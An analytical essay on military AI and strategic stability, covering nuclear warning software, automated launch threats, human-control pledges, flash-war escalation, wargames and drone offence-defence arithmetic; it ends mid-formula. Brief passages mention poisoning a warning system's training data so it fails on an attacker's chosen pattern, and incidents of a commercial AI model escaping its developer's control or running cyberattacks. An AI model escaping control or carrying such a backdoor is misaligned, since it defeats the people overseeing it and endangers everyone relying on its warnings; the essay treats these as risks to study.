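Horowitz writes that a warning algorithm would have to learn from simulated data, since there is no large collection of nuclear attacks. This is too strong for individual launches, because states have tested missiles for decades and their sensors have recorded many of the flights. But no recording exists of hundreds of missiles rising at once while an enemy disrupts satellites and communications. Programmers have to invent examples of such an attack, and the software learns their assumptions about how the enemy would carry it out. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes the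 same point about data for fighting a nuclear war: "there is none."

Someone could also cause a false alarm deliberately, although the calculation above treats false alarms as random accidents. An attacker could feed a sensor false signals, known as spoofing, to hide a real launch, and a third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight could use spoofing to imitate one. Hackers might also corrupt the training data so that the system failed only when it encountered a pattern they had chosen. A system's average error rate is a poor measure of this risk, because an attacker can choose when to cause the error and would probably choose a crisis.

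### Whether AI would make nuclear war more likely

Horowitz sets out arguments on both sides. The pessimistic argument is that a false warning could go unchallenged, either because a state has removed officers like Stanislav Petrov, who judged a 1983 missile warning to be false, or because such officers have come to trust the machine too much. Fast conventional warfare could add to the danger. A government that fears losing a war within hours, before it can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons, may adopt launch on warning or let local commanders fire without further orders. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower deliberation, Horowitz also expects people to rely more on intuition when time is short.

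Many of these scenarios, however, assume that armed forces behave against their own interests. Militaries test their equipment strictly, and they want weapons that work and control over the most destructive ones. Leaders also generally dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. Human operators make mistakes too, especially when they are tired or badly trained. A rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily push a government into a blind nuclear decision, since nuclear war plans already allow for setbacks in a conventional war.

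Faster detection could give leaders more time to decide. If software cut detection and assessment from eight minutes to three, a leader would have five more minutes to ask whether the alarm was false. Whether this helps depends on how the government uses the extra time. It could use it for a second check, or it could decide that launching on warning, once too rushed, was now practical, which would make the country more dependent on the software.

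The argument that militaries want control is reasonable but not decisive. Soviet leaders wanted control too, but they developed Perimeter because they also feared that an attack would kill them before they could order retaliation.

Horowitz tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that each may be right at a different time. In his model, a new technology passes through three stages. In the first, people expect more of it than it can do, and their overconfidence leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. He considers this stage the most dangerous for strategic stability. In the second, the trust gap, the technology has improved but people trust it less than they should, perhaps after accidents. In the third, calibration, experience brings people's trust roughly into line with what the technology can do.

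The trust gap also has drawbacks. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, and this probably hurt their army's performance. In nuclear warning, a government that distrusted a good system might not use it to identify a false alarm. But Horowitz adds that slightly too much distrust could be useful here because it guards against automation bias.

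Horowitz calls the model notional and accepts that some technologies skip the early hype. The model is harder to apply to nuclear warning. People become calibrated by seeing how often a system is right, but warning officers can only learn how often it raises false alarms, not how often it would miss a real attack, because there have been none. Each major software change also makes some of their experience out of date. Training helps, and Horowitz recommends it, but officers may never become fully calibrated.

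### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz's main prediction is that states with less confidence in their second-strike capability will take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces. A state that expects an attack to destroy its missiles or kill its leaders may accept a higher risk of accident in exchange for more certain retaliation, while a state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from software that is faster but less reliable. Senior American officials' lack of enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks fits this prediction.

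Russia fits the prediction less neatly because it has a very large arsenal but has shown more interest in nuclear-armed drones than any other state. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's perceived conventional weakness against the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This explanation is plausible, but it adds a second cause. If either kind of weakness can explain risky automation, fewer cases can count against the prediction.

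He adds a third cause, the type of government. A dictator who distrusts his officers may want fewer people between himself and the launch, and algorithms could replace them. North Korea has both a dictatorship and vulnerable forces, so if it turned to automation, observers could not tell which of the two was the cause.

To test the prediction, researchers would need to rank the nuclear-armed states by how secure each believed its forces were before it could adopt the new systems. They would then compare the ranking with what each state automated, such as the assessment of alarms or the transfer of launch authority. If France automated more of this work than Pakistan did, that would be evidence against the prediction. Tracking one country over time would be more informative because its type of government usually stays the same. For example, if China's nuclear build-up makes its leaders more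 confident that they could retaliate, their interest in risky automation should fall.

Such evidence will be hard to get, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and all of them keep their command systems secret. An experiment could at least test the motive. Researchers could describe the same warning software to a few hundred officers, tell half of them that a first strike would destroy most of their country's missiles, and ask all of them how much authority they would give the software.

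### Threats backed by automatic launch

A state might also automate its nuclear forces to frighten an opponent. A threat of nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling proposed creating a risk that the threatener does not fully control. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automatic launch takes this further. A leader can back down at the last moment, but a program without an override will launch when its sensors report the trigger, even if launching makes no sense.

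*Out of the Loop Again*, first circulated in 2025, tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets, in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin makes the final decision. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's warning system detects NATO launching missiles or deploying strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real.

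| Study | Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation; 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, against 10.9% |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
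| October 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament | About 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

For the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the first study's statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. Each participant in these two studies read one version. The MPs each read both, in random order, because so few took part. Reading both makes small differences easier to detect but also lets participants see what the researchers have changed.

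The findings give some support to the idea that automation strengthens a threat, but they are inconsistent. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make people back down by making the threat more believable. The public found the threat more believable in both studies but was clearly less willing to defy it in only one. The MPs were less willing to defy it but did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine's behaviour, or thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Either explanation could be true, but they proposed both after seeing the results and did not test them.

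In the first study, automation also raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points, but MPs' estimates did not differ significantly. Automation did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat or its support for military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to increase both, to the disadvantage of the state making the threat.

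A real government would find the threat harder to make. Participants knew from the scenario that the system was switched on, but a real opponent would have to be convinced, and software is hard to display. The threatening state would also bear the risk of error itself. Strike aircraft take off for exercises and patrols, so a system triggered by their deployment has many more chances to misfire than one that waits for a nuclear explosion. Still, a state with a secure second-strike arsenal might automate to win a confrontation, a motive that Horowitz's prediction about insecure states does not cover.

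### Commitments to human control

The Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a formal statement of American nuclear policy, that a person would take part in every step "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to extend the promise beyond the launch itself to warning and assessment. The promise does not specify how much time the person must have, or whether they must be able to check the software's conclusion against other evidence.

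In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Their statement covers only that decision, so a state could automate nearly all of its warning system and still comply, as long as a person gave the final order. It would not cover the job of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose judgement mattered in 1983, when he reported a missile warning as a false alarm.

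Congress adopted a version of the principle in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The section makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The American commitment has survived the change of administration. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he did not plan a new formal posture review and that the first Trump administration's 2018 review was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). That left it unclear whether the 2022 wording still stood, but in May the administration repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" in its report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Arms Control Association's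 *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is now conducting a less formal review of nuclear strategy.

Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment in August 2022. Russia told the 2026 review conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for humans to bear ultimate responsibility and for weapons to remain under human control. India has said nuclear decisions will stay under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. Horowitz's prediction suggests that North Korea would be the most tempted to automate.

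As of July 2026, the association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. Two months later, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without a shared definition, the United States and China could use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* also cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems despite the 2024 statement.

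National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control* reports that Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, in a letter of 15 September, asked Trump to obtain a direct commitment from Xi on nuclear launches. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the commitment described afterwards was broader and vaguer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

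The written declaration that the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin that day does not mention AI. In the text Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They have few existing arrangements to build on. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February without a successor, and the May review conference ended without agreement.

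*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania institute that Horowitz directs, nevertheless describes AI as one of the more promising subjects for nuclear diplomacy. Governments have disavowed algorithms that launch weapons by themselves fairly easily, but they have not yet formally committed to renouncing them. The Shenzhen understanding does not change that. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They have also yet to decide which operations count as major and what the human involved must do.

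## Unintended escalation between fast automated forces

The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen concerns major military operations. Wars can also start with small clashes that no president orders, such as an exchange of fire between two patrol boats. Automated forces could turn such a clash into a battle before anyone with the authority to stop it knows what has happened.

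### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when leaders choose it for its effect. A government losing a border war might send a swarm of drones to attack airfields deep in enemy territory, to show that it will widen the war unless the enemy stops.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act affects the opponent in a way nobody foresaw. Suppose a government sends twenty autonomous surveillance drones to the border to get earlier warning of an attack. The neighbour's software classifies the flights as preparation for an invasion, and the neighbour puts its missiles on alert.

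Accidental escalation follows from an event nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised attack. For example, a software fault might cause an uncrewed boat to sink a coastguard vessel.

*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, points out that an autonomous system can follow its programming exactly and still do something its commander would not have wanted from a person in the same position. Such cases are hard to classify because nothing has malfunctioned, yet nobody wanted the result. Testing can help prevent malfunctions by revealing faults, but it may miss a rule that works as written and is wrong for the situation.

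### How a flash war could start

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer described the best-known mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Two rivals deploy autonomous weapons close to each other, for example in a narrow strait. Missiles would arrive within seconds, and a system that waits for a person's approval may not survive, so each side allows its weapons to return fire by themselves. Then one weapon wrongly detects an attack, for example by mistaking a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, and fires. The other side's weapons respond to the real attack, and nearby units join in. Scharre calls the result a "flash war".

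Suppose each side answers an attack with *k* times as many shots as it received, and each answer takes two seconds. If *k* is 1.2, a single shot grows to a salvo of about six after 20 seconds and about 38 after 40 seconds. If *k* is 0.8, the exchange has nearly died out after 20 seconds. Speed alone therefore does not cause the escalation, but it leaves an officer who needs a minute to understand what is happening no time to lower *k* from 1.2 to 0.8.

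Both sides keep their software secret, so neither can test its own against the other's beforehand. Each may have tested its own weapons thoroughly and still not know what the two forces will do together.

Governments may accept the risk of unintended escalation because they fear being slower than their rivals. Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans about "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. CNAS argues that the same fear could lead armed forces to cut their testing short.

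The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon after. Automated trading programs contributed to the fall by responding to a large sell order and to one another. The important similarity is that programs whose owners do not know each other's rules can produce an outcome that no owner planned. CNAS adds that such interactions can arise even between fairly simple algorithms.

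The comparison is weaker in other respects. A five-second halt in trading of a key futures contract helped to end the crash, and exchanges later cancelled some of the trades. No outside authority can halt a naval battle or reverse a sinking, which makes the military case worse. But trading programs can send almost unlimited orders, while boats run out of missiles and reinforcements take hours to arrive. A flash war at sea would probably stop before it spread unless people decided to continue it. Cyberattacks fit the comparison better because they do not have to cross any distance.

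So the argument is much stronger for a sudden skirmish than for a sudden general war. CNAS accepts that in most cases people would still decide how to respond to an incident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects repeated and deadly AI mistakes, but he told Voice of America in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war.

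### Signals of restraint

Whether people continue a fight depends partly on what they think the other side wants. Rivals often keep a crisis small by showing restraint, as when a captain fires a warning shot instead of aiming at the hull, or turns away after a near-collision. This works only if the force at the scene carries out the gesture, the other side notices it, and that side's leaders believe it was intended.

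Autonomous systems can make it harder for rivals to convey and read each other's intentions. A captain can act on an instruction such as CNAS's example, "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but a machine needs it as a set of rules, and programmers cannot anticipate every encounter. The other side's threat-detection software may register that a ship has turned without recognising the turn as a concession. If an autonomous drone shoots at soldiers, their government cannot easily tell whether the rival's leaders meant it as a message or never wanted it to happen.

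Leaders may also be unable to stop a system they have already sent. Armed forces value autonomy partly because it lets a drone continue its mission when the enemy jams its radio link, but the jamming also blocks any order to return. The drone could attack hours after a ceasefire and wreck peace negotiations. CNAS notes that this problem is old, since British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in 1815 after their governments' negotiators had signed a peace treaty. Governments have never fully controlled their soldiers, so the question is whether autonomous systems are harder to control than soldiers with poor communications.

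In *Algorithmic Stability*, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies dispute the argument about missed signals. They argue that warning software would have learned from many cases in which a state increased its surveillance and very few in which war followed, so it would tend to treat extra surveillance flights as routine. Their reasoning is sound for ordinary times, but a severe crisis would look little like the software's training data.

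### Attacks that touch nuclear systems

Nuclear and non-nuclear forces are entangled when they share bases, sensors or command systems, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. Barry Posen analysed the basic danger in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). NATO planned to attack Soviet air defences and submarines in a conventional war, and Soviet leaders might have seen the losses as the start of an attempt to disarm them. James Acton, in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), focused on command and warning systems that serve both kinds of force. A satellite that detects nuclear missiles can also help to intercept conventional ones, which gives an enemy a purely conventional reason to attack it.

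James Johnson extended the argument to AI in 2020. Suppose software ranks an enemy radar high on a list of targets because the radar guides air-defence missiles, but the database does not record that it also watches for nuclear missiles. A staff that approves ten targets a day might discover this, but probably not if it has three hundred on its list. If an officer approves the strike, the enemy loses part of its nuclear warning system and cannot tell whether a nuclear attack will follow. It may then come closer to its first-strike threshold, the estimated probability of attack at which striking first looks better than waiting.

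Software could also reduce this risk by checking all three hundred targets against a list of nuclear sites in less than a second. But the list has to be right, and states conceal which of their facilities have nuclear roles. AI may help identify those facilities, although a rival might then suspect that the attacker wants the information for a disarming strike.

Attacks on AI systems create another form of entanglement. If a state's leaders rely on software to understand a crisis, its data centres and communication links become attractive targets. Some players in CSIS's games worried that cutting a rival's communications would leave its algorithms giving advice based on old information.

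### What players did in wargames

RAND, an American research institute, ran one of the earliest wargames on these questions. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the game, which was set in a future East Asian crisis between forces using AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis. The game was exploratory and had no comparison group, so it shows how such escalation could happen but not how often it would.

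Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by contrast, suggests that using uncrewed aircraft can limit escalation. Groups of players faced versions of the same crisis in which they lost either a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft, and those who lost an uncrewed aircraft chose a milder response. With no dead or captured crew, leaders have less reason to feel they must retaliate.

CSIS ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players advised the fictional country of Green, whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple. Green and Purple both had a nuclear second-strike capability. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, which received the same briefing except that only one group's intelligence estimate made clear how capable Purple's AI was. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated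 in every round, whatever the players did.

In the opening crisis, each player picked three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 to 6 by severity. In the second round, Purple hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the last round, Purple attacked across the region, striking Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons, so the round also tested entanglement.

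| Choice | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Did the groups differ significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of first responses | More at level 1 (10, against 4) | More at level 3 (60%, against 36%) | Not in overall severity |
| Preferred target in Purple's forces | Systems that support decisions | Weapons | No |
| Estimated risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Response to the region-wide attack | Limited strikes | More aggressive, but not nuclear | Yes |

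Players who knew about Purple's AI expected it to notice small signals, and used them while looking for a way out. Players without that knowledge probed with stronger moves to find out what Purple could do. When the fighting spread, they argued for "escalating to de-escalate", with a heavier strike to compensate for what they did not know. CSIS suggests that testing a rival to reduce uncertainty could itself be inadvertent escalation.

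Jensen, Atalan and Macias go too far when they read the mostly similar results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games could show the effect of not knowing about a rival's AI but not the effect of AI itself. With about 15 players in each group, only a very large difference would reliably have been statistically significant. They themselves call for more players, more non-American players and a condition without AI.

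The wargames' results conflict less than they appear to, because the games examine different parts of a crisis. In RAND's game, automated forces could act before people had settled on a response. Lin-Greenberg studied how people respond after they lose a machine, and CSIS studied how they behave when they know little about a rival's machines. Players in both of these games had time to talk. Their restraint is encouraging for incidents that leave people time to decide, but it is little evidence of what would happen in the first 40 seconds of an exchange between two autonomous fleets.

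### Restraint by leaders and cheap losses

It is reasonable to think leaders would step in before automated forces escalated a crisis unintentionally. CSIS considers it unlikely that any senior leader would hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, and its players looked for ways to slow events down. A president who wants to keep options open can order autonomous ships to stay in port or withdraw their permission to fire.

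Leaders can give up more control than they realise. A minister who approves an automatic defence for one ship may not know that fifty ships now share the same rule and a common data network. The pressure to delegate to machines is also strongest where opposing forces are closest together, and where a mistake is therefore most likely to provoke a reply.

The evidence on uncrewed losses is stronger, and at least one real case fits it. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said he had been told the strike might kill 150 people, and that this was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

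But drones may also make incidents more common, because states may send them where they would not risk a pilot, and rivals may be quicker to shoot them down. If drones made incidents three times as common and each incident half as likely to escalate, the total risk of escalation would rise by 50 per cent. Lin-Greenberg's result concerns only how likely each incident is to escalate. It also depends on how the drone's attack or loss affects people, since a drone that kills twenty sailors puts their government under the same pressure to respond as any other weapon would.

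### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as notification or a hotline, meant to reduce the risk of unintended war. One of the best known is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies, set up ways to announce naval movements and provided for regular consultation. CNAS proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, especially in the air and at sea, with rules for their behaviour near other forces, notice of deployments in disputed areas and possibly a hotline.

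Such an agreement would help most against a flash war. A rival can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even though inspectors cannot see what its software will do. CNAS discusses a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous systems fire only if someone fires at them. If everyone followed it, only a false detection could start an exchange, so the rule would work better with a minimum distance between forces and a limit on the size of any automatic reply. Compliance in peacetime would be weak evidence of compliance in wartime, because a state can change the software overnight.

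CNAS suggests that states mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio broadcasts so that others can recognize them. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show that the aircraft is carrying missiles, but a light that means "autonomous" doesn't prove that the system is autonomous, and a state could gain by using it to deceive others. A signal that others trusted but misunderstood could be more dangerous than no signal.

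The agreement would do little about entanglement, because it would govern encounters in peacetime or a crisis, while the worst attacks on shared systems would come in war. CSIS proposes norms or treaties to limit attacks on the computers that process information and support decisions in rival nuclear states. These would address the right problem, but states would have to give up attractive targets. Players who knew about Purple's AI wanted to attack the systems that supported its leaders' decisions.

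Earlier agreements have had mixed results. The United States and China signed one on maritime consultation in 1998 and another on air and sea encounters in 2014, but incidents have continued. India and China fought on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several agreements, but both sides generally avoided firearms, as they had promised, and CNAS thinks this probably reduced the number of deaths. An incidents agreement for drones might similarly keep clashes smaller without preventing them. Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of China's army advocated such measures for military AI in 2020, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

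### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. By late 2024 more than fifty states had endorsed it, though China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding, but endorsing states agree, among other things, to test their systems rigorously and to be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended ways.

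Testing makes an accidental first shot less likely, and a working off-switch would help leaders enforce a ceasefire. But a state testing alone cannot discover how its weapons will interact with a rival's, and an off-switch depends on a communication link that the enemy will be trying to jam. The text does not specifically address conventional attacks on shared warning systems. Its most serious weakness is that the most likely opponents of the United States have not signed it, since a flash war arises from the interaction between both sides' forces.

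CNAS points out that persuading a rival to test its weapons more carefully would make them more effective as well as safer. A government would have to decide whether it feared accidents more than a stronger rival.

### The US–China incident channel

China has been willing to discuss a hotline. In September 2026 the United States proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). A few days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, and neither defines an incident. The main difference is that the White House refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while China's State Council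 refers to "AI incidents".

On 10 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described the channel as something that a new dialogue in Shenzhen would create. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. By late November, there was no public sign that it was operating.

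Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving American or Chinese AI models. His description suggests incidents such as a commercial model escaping its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack, and may not cover a naval drone that opens fire. The two governments have a separate plan for military incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

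Officials from both defence ministries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, negotiations on the memorandum were moving slowly because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope, according to *SCMP*, Kommersant's summary of South China Morning Post reporting. Experts cited there consider existing arrangements suitable only for tactical incidents such as collisions, not for a crisis over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons.

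Even a well-run channel would be too slow to stop an exchange that lasts 40 seconds. Afterwards, though, a government could use it to explain that its drone had malfunctioned and that it had ordered the others back. This would directly address the uncertainty about intentions, and could also help after a mistaken strike on a warning radar. But the other side would have to believe the explanation, and a deliberate attacker would have good reason to offer the same one.

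A crisis hotline also works only if the other government answers. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but actual contacts remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Cutting communications in protest removes them when tensions are high and an accident is most dangerous.

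The United States sent technical experts to talks on military AI in Geneva in May 2024, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises this mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, written before the September announcement, warned that leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies could assess models, set thresholds and authorise a response. Joint exercises would be a cheap way to start. Officials could rehearse a case in which an autonomous boat sinks a patrol vessel at three in the morning, and find out who answers the call and how long it takes to confirm that the other autonomous boats have stopped firing.

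## Stability between conventional forces

Conventional stability exists when neither side is tempted to attack by the prospect of winning quickly or with few losses using its non-nuclear forces. A clash between patrol boats, for example, is less likely to grow into a large war if neither government believes it could win one quickly. When conventional stability fails, a government may attack simply because it sees an opportunity, rather than out of fear, as in the crises that Schelling described.

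### Surprise attack in Cold War Europe

NATO adopted the term in the 1980s, when its members feared that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could overrun West Germany before reinforcements arrived. NATO (1988) said that the Soviet Union had half of the active divisions between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact could also bring up reinforcements from a few hundred kilometres away, while many of NATO's had to cross the Atlantic. NATO worried most about a surprise attack that seized territory, which requires mobile forces with heavy firepower close to the border. It therefore concentrated on tanks and artillery, and regarded the number of soldiers as an imprecise guide to a force's ability to attack.

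*Conventional Deterrence* (1983), by the American political scientist John Mearsheimer, describes three strategies an attacker can choose from. In a blitzkrieg, tanks break through at a few points and drive deep into the rear, so that the defending army collapses quickly. In a war of attrition, the attacker wears the defender down through repeated battles with heavy losses. With a limited-aims strategy, the attacker seizes some territory by surprise and then defends it. Mearsheimer argues that deterrence tends to fail when leaders think a blitzkrieg will work, and to hold when they expect attrition. In acTVism's *Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026), he applies the same scheme to the forces that Russia and Ukraine had in February 2022.

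In 1982 John Mearsheimer concluded that the Soviet Union could not win quickly in Europe. But according to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, most such assessments neglected NATO's actual doctrine, force structure and plans. Assessments of forces that use AI call for the same caution, because even less of the relevant information is public.

The fear of a quick defeat persisted after the Cold War. Gerson, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, considers the United States' ability to prevent a fait accompli central to modern conventional deterrence. A fait accompli is a victory that an opponent wins before substantial American forces arrive.

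NATO and the Warsaw Pact used a treaty to try to remove the option of surprise attack. Negotiations began in March 1989, according to NTI, an American security organisation, and the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. The treaty (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993) limits each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. It also sets lower limits for smaller zones, such as 10,300 tanks in active units for each alliance in an area stretching from Britain to the western Soviet Union.

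According to *CFE and Military Stability in Europe*, these zones stopped either side from massing enough equipment for a surprise attack without violating the treaty. The participants destroyed some 50,000 pieces of equipment and carried out about 2,700 inspections. But the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* points out that the treaty mainly cut Soviet forces, which would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. Political change may therefore explain much of the stability that followed. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO's members then suspended the treaty.

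The longer phrase "strategic conventional stability" has no settled definition and does not seem to be an established scholarly term. *Strategic Conventional Weapons and Stability* (Miasnikov, 2012) has the closest wording, but it is about whether smaller nuclear forces would survive an attack. The phrase is a useful name for conventional stability where non-nuclear forces could decide a war, as they might have in Europe in the 1980s.

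### Cheap mass and the attacker

The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defending forces, the ratio is 3 to 1, and a lower ratio would make attack more tempting.

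One argument that AI will lower the ratio is that it makes large drone forces easier to operate. Flying 5,000 drones remotely takes a great many pilots and radio links, whereas drones that navigate and coordinate by themselves need far fewer. When Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he told officers that "today we need both quality and quantity", The Straits Times reported.

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, showed during the First World War why numbers matter so much when every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each side then loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units times their effectiveness, and it follows that a force's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its number. Suppose 200 cheap drones of effectiveness 1 meet 100 expensive drones of effectiveness 3. Their strengths are

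1 × 200² = 40,000 and 3 × 100² = 30,000,

so the cheap drones win. The difference of 10,000 stays constant throughout the fight. When the last expensive drone is gone, the square of the number of cheap drones left is therefore 10,000, which means that about 100 survive. The expensive drones would have to be four times as effective to make up for being half as numerous.

The square law depends on every drone being able to find and reach targets. If jamming breaks the battle up into separate duels, a side's strength is just its number of drones times their effectiveness. The comparison is then 200 against 300, and the expensive drones win with about 33 left.

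The square law favours the side with more drones, which could be the defender, since it can buy cheap drones too. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with thousands of uncrewed systems if China invaded. The attacker's advantage comes from choosing the time and place of the attack, while the defender has to protect many places at once.

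Suppose a naval base has 50 interceptors, fires one at each incoming drone and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If 40 drones attack, 4 get through on average. If 100 attack, the interceptors stop 45 of the 50 they engage and the other 50 meet no defence, so 55 get through. Sending two and a half times as many drones therefore gets nearly fourteen times as many through. With 100 interceptors, the base would let only 10 of the 100 drones through. But if an interceptor costs ten times as much as a drone, the attacker could buy 500 more drones for the price of the 50 extra interceptors.

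The defender's position also worsens if both sides grow at the same rate. With 50 drones against 50 interceptors, 5 get through, and with 100 against 100, 10 do. A base that can survive 8 hits is safe in the smaller battle but not in the larger one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, call this offensive scaling. They use a standard formula for missile defence, in which the expected number of hits is

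*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*),

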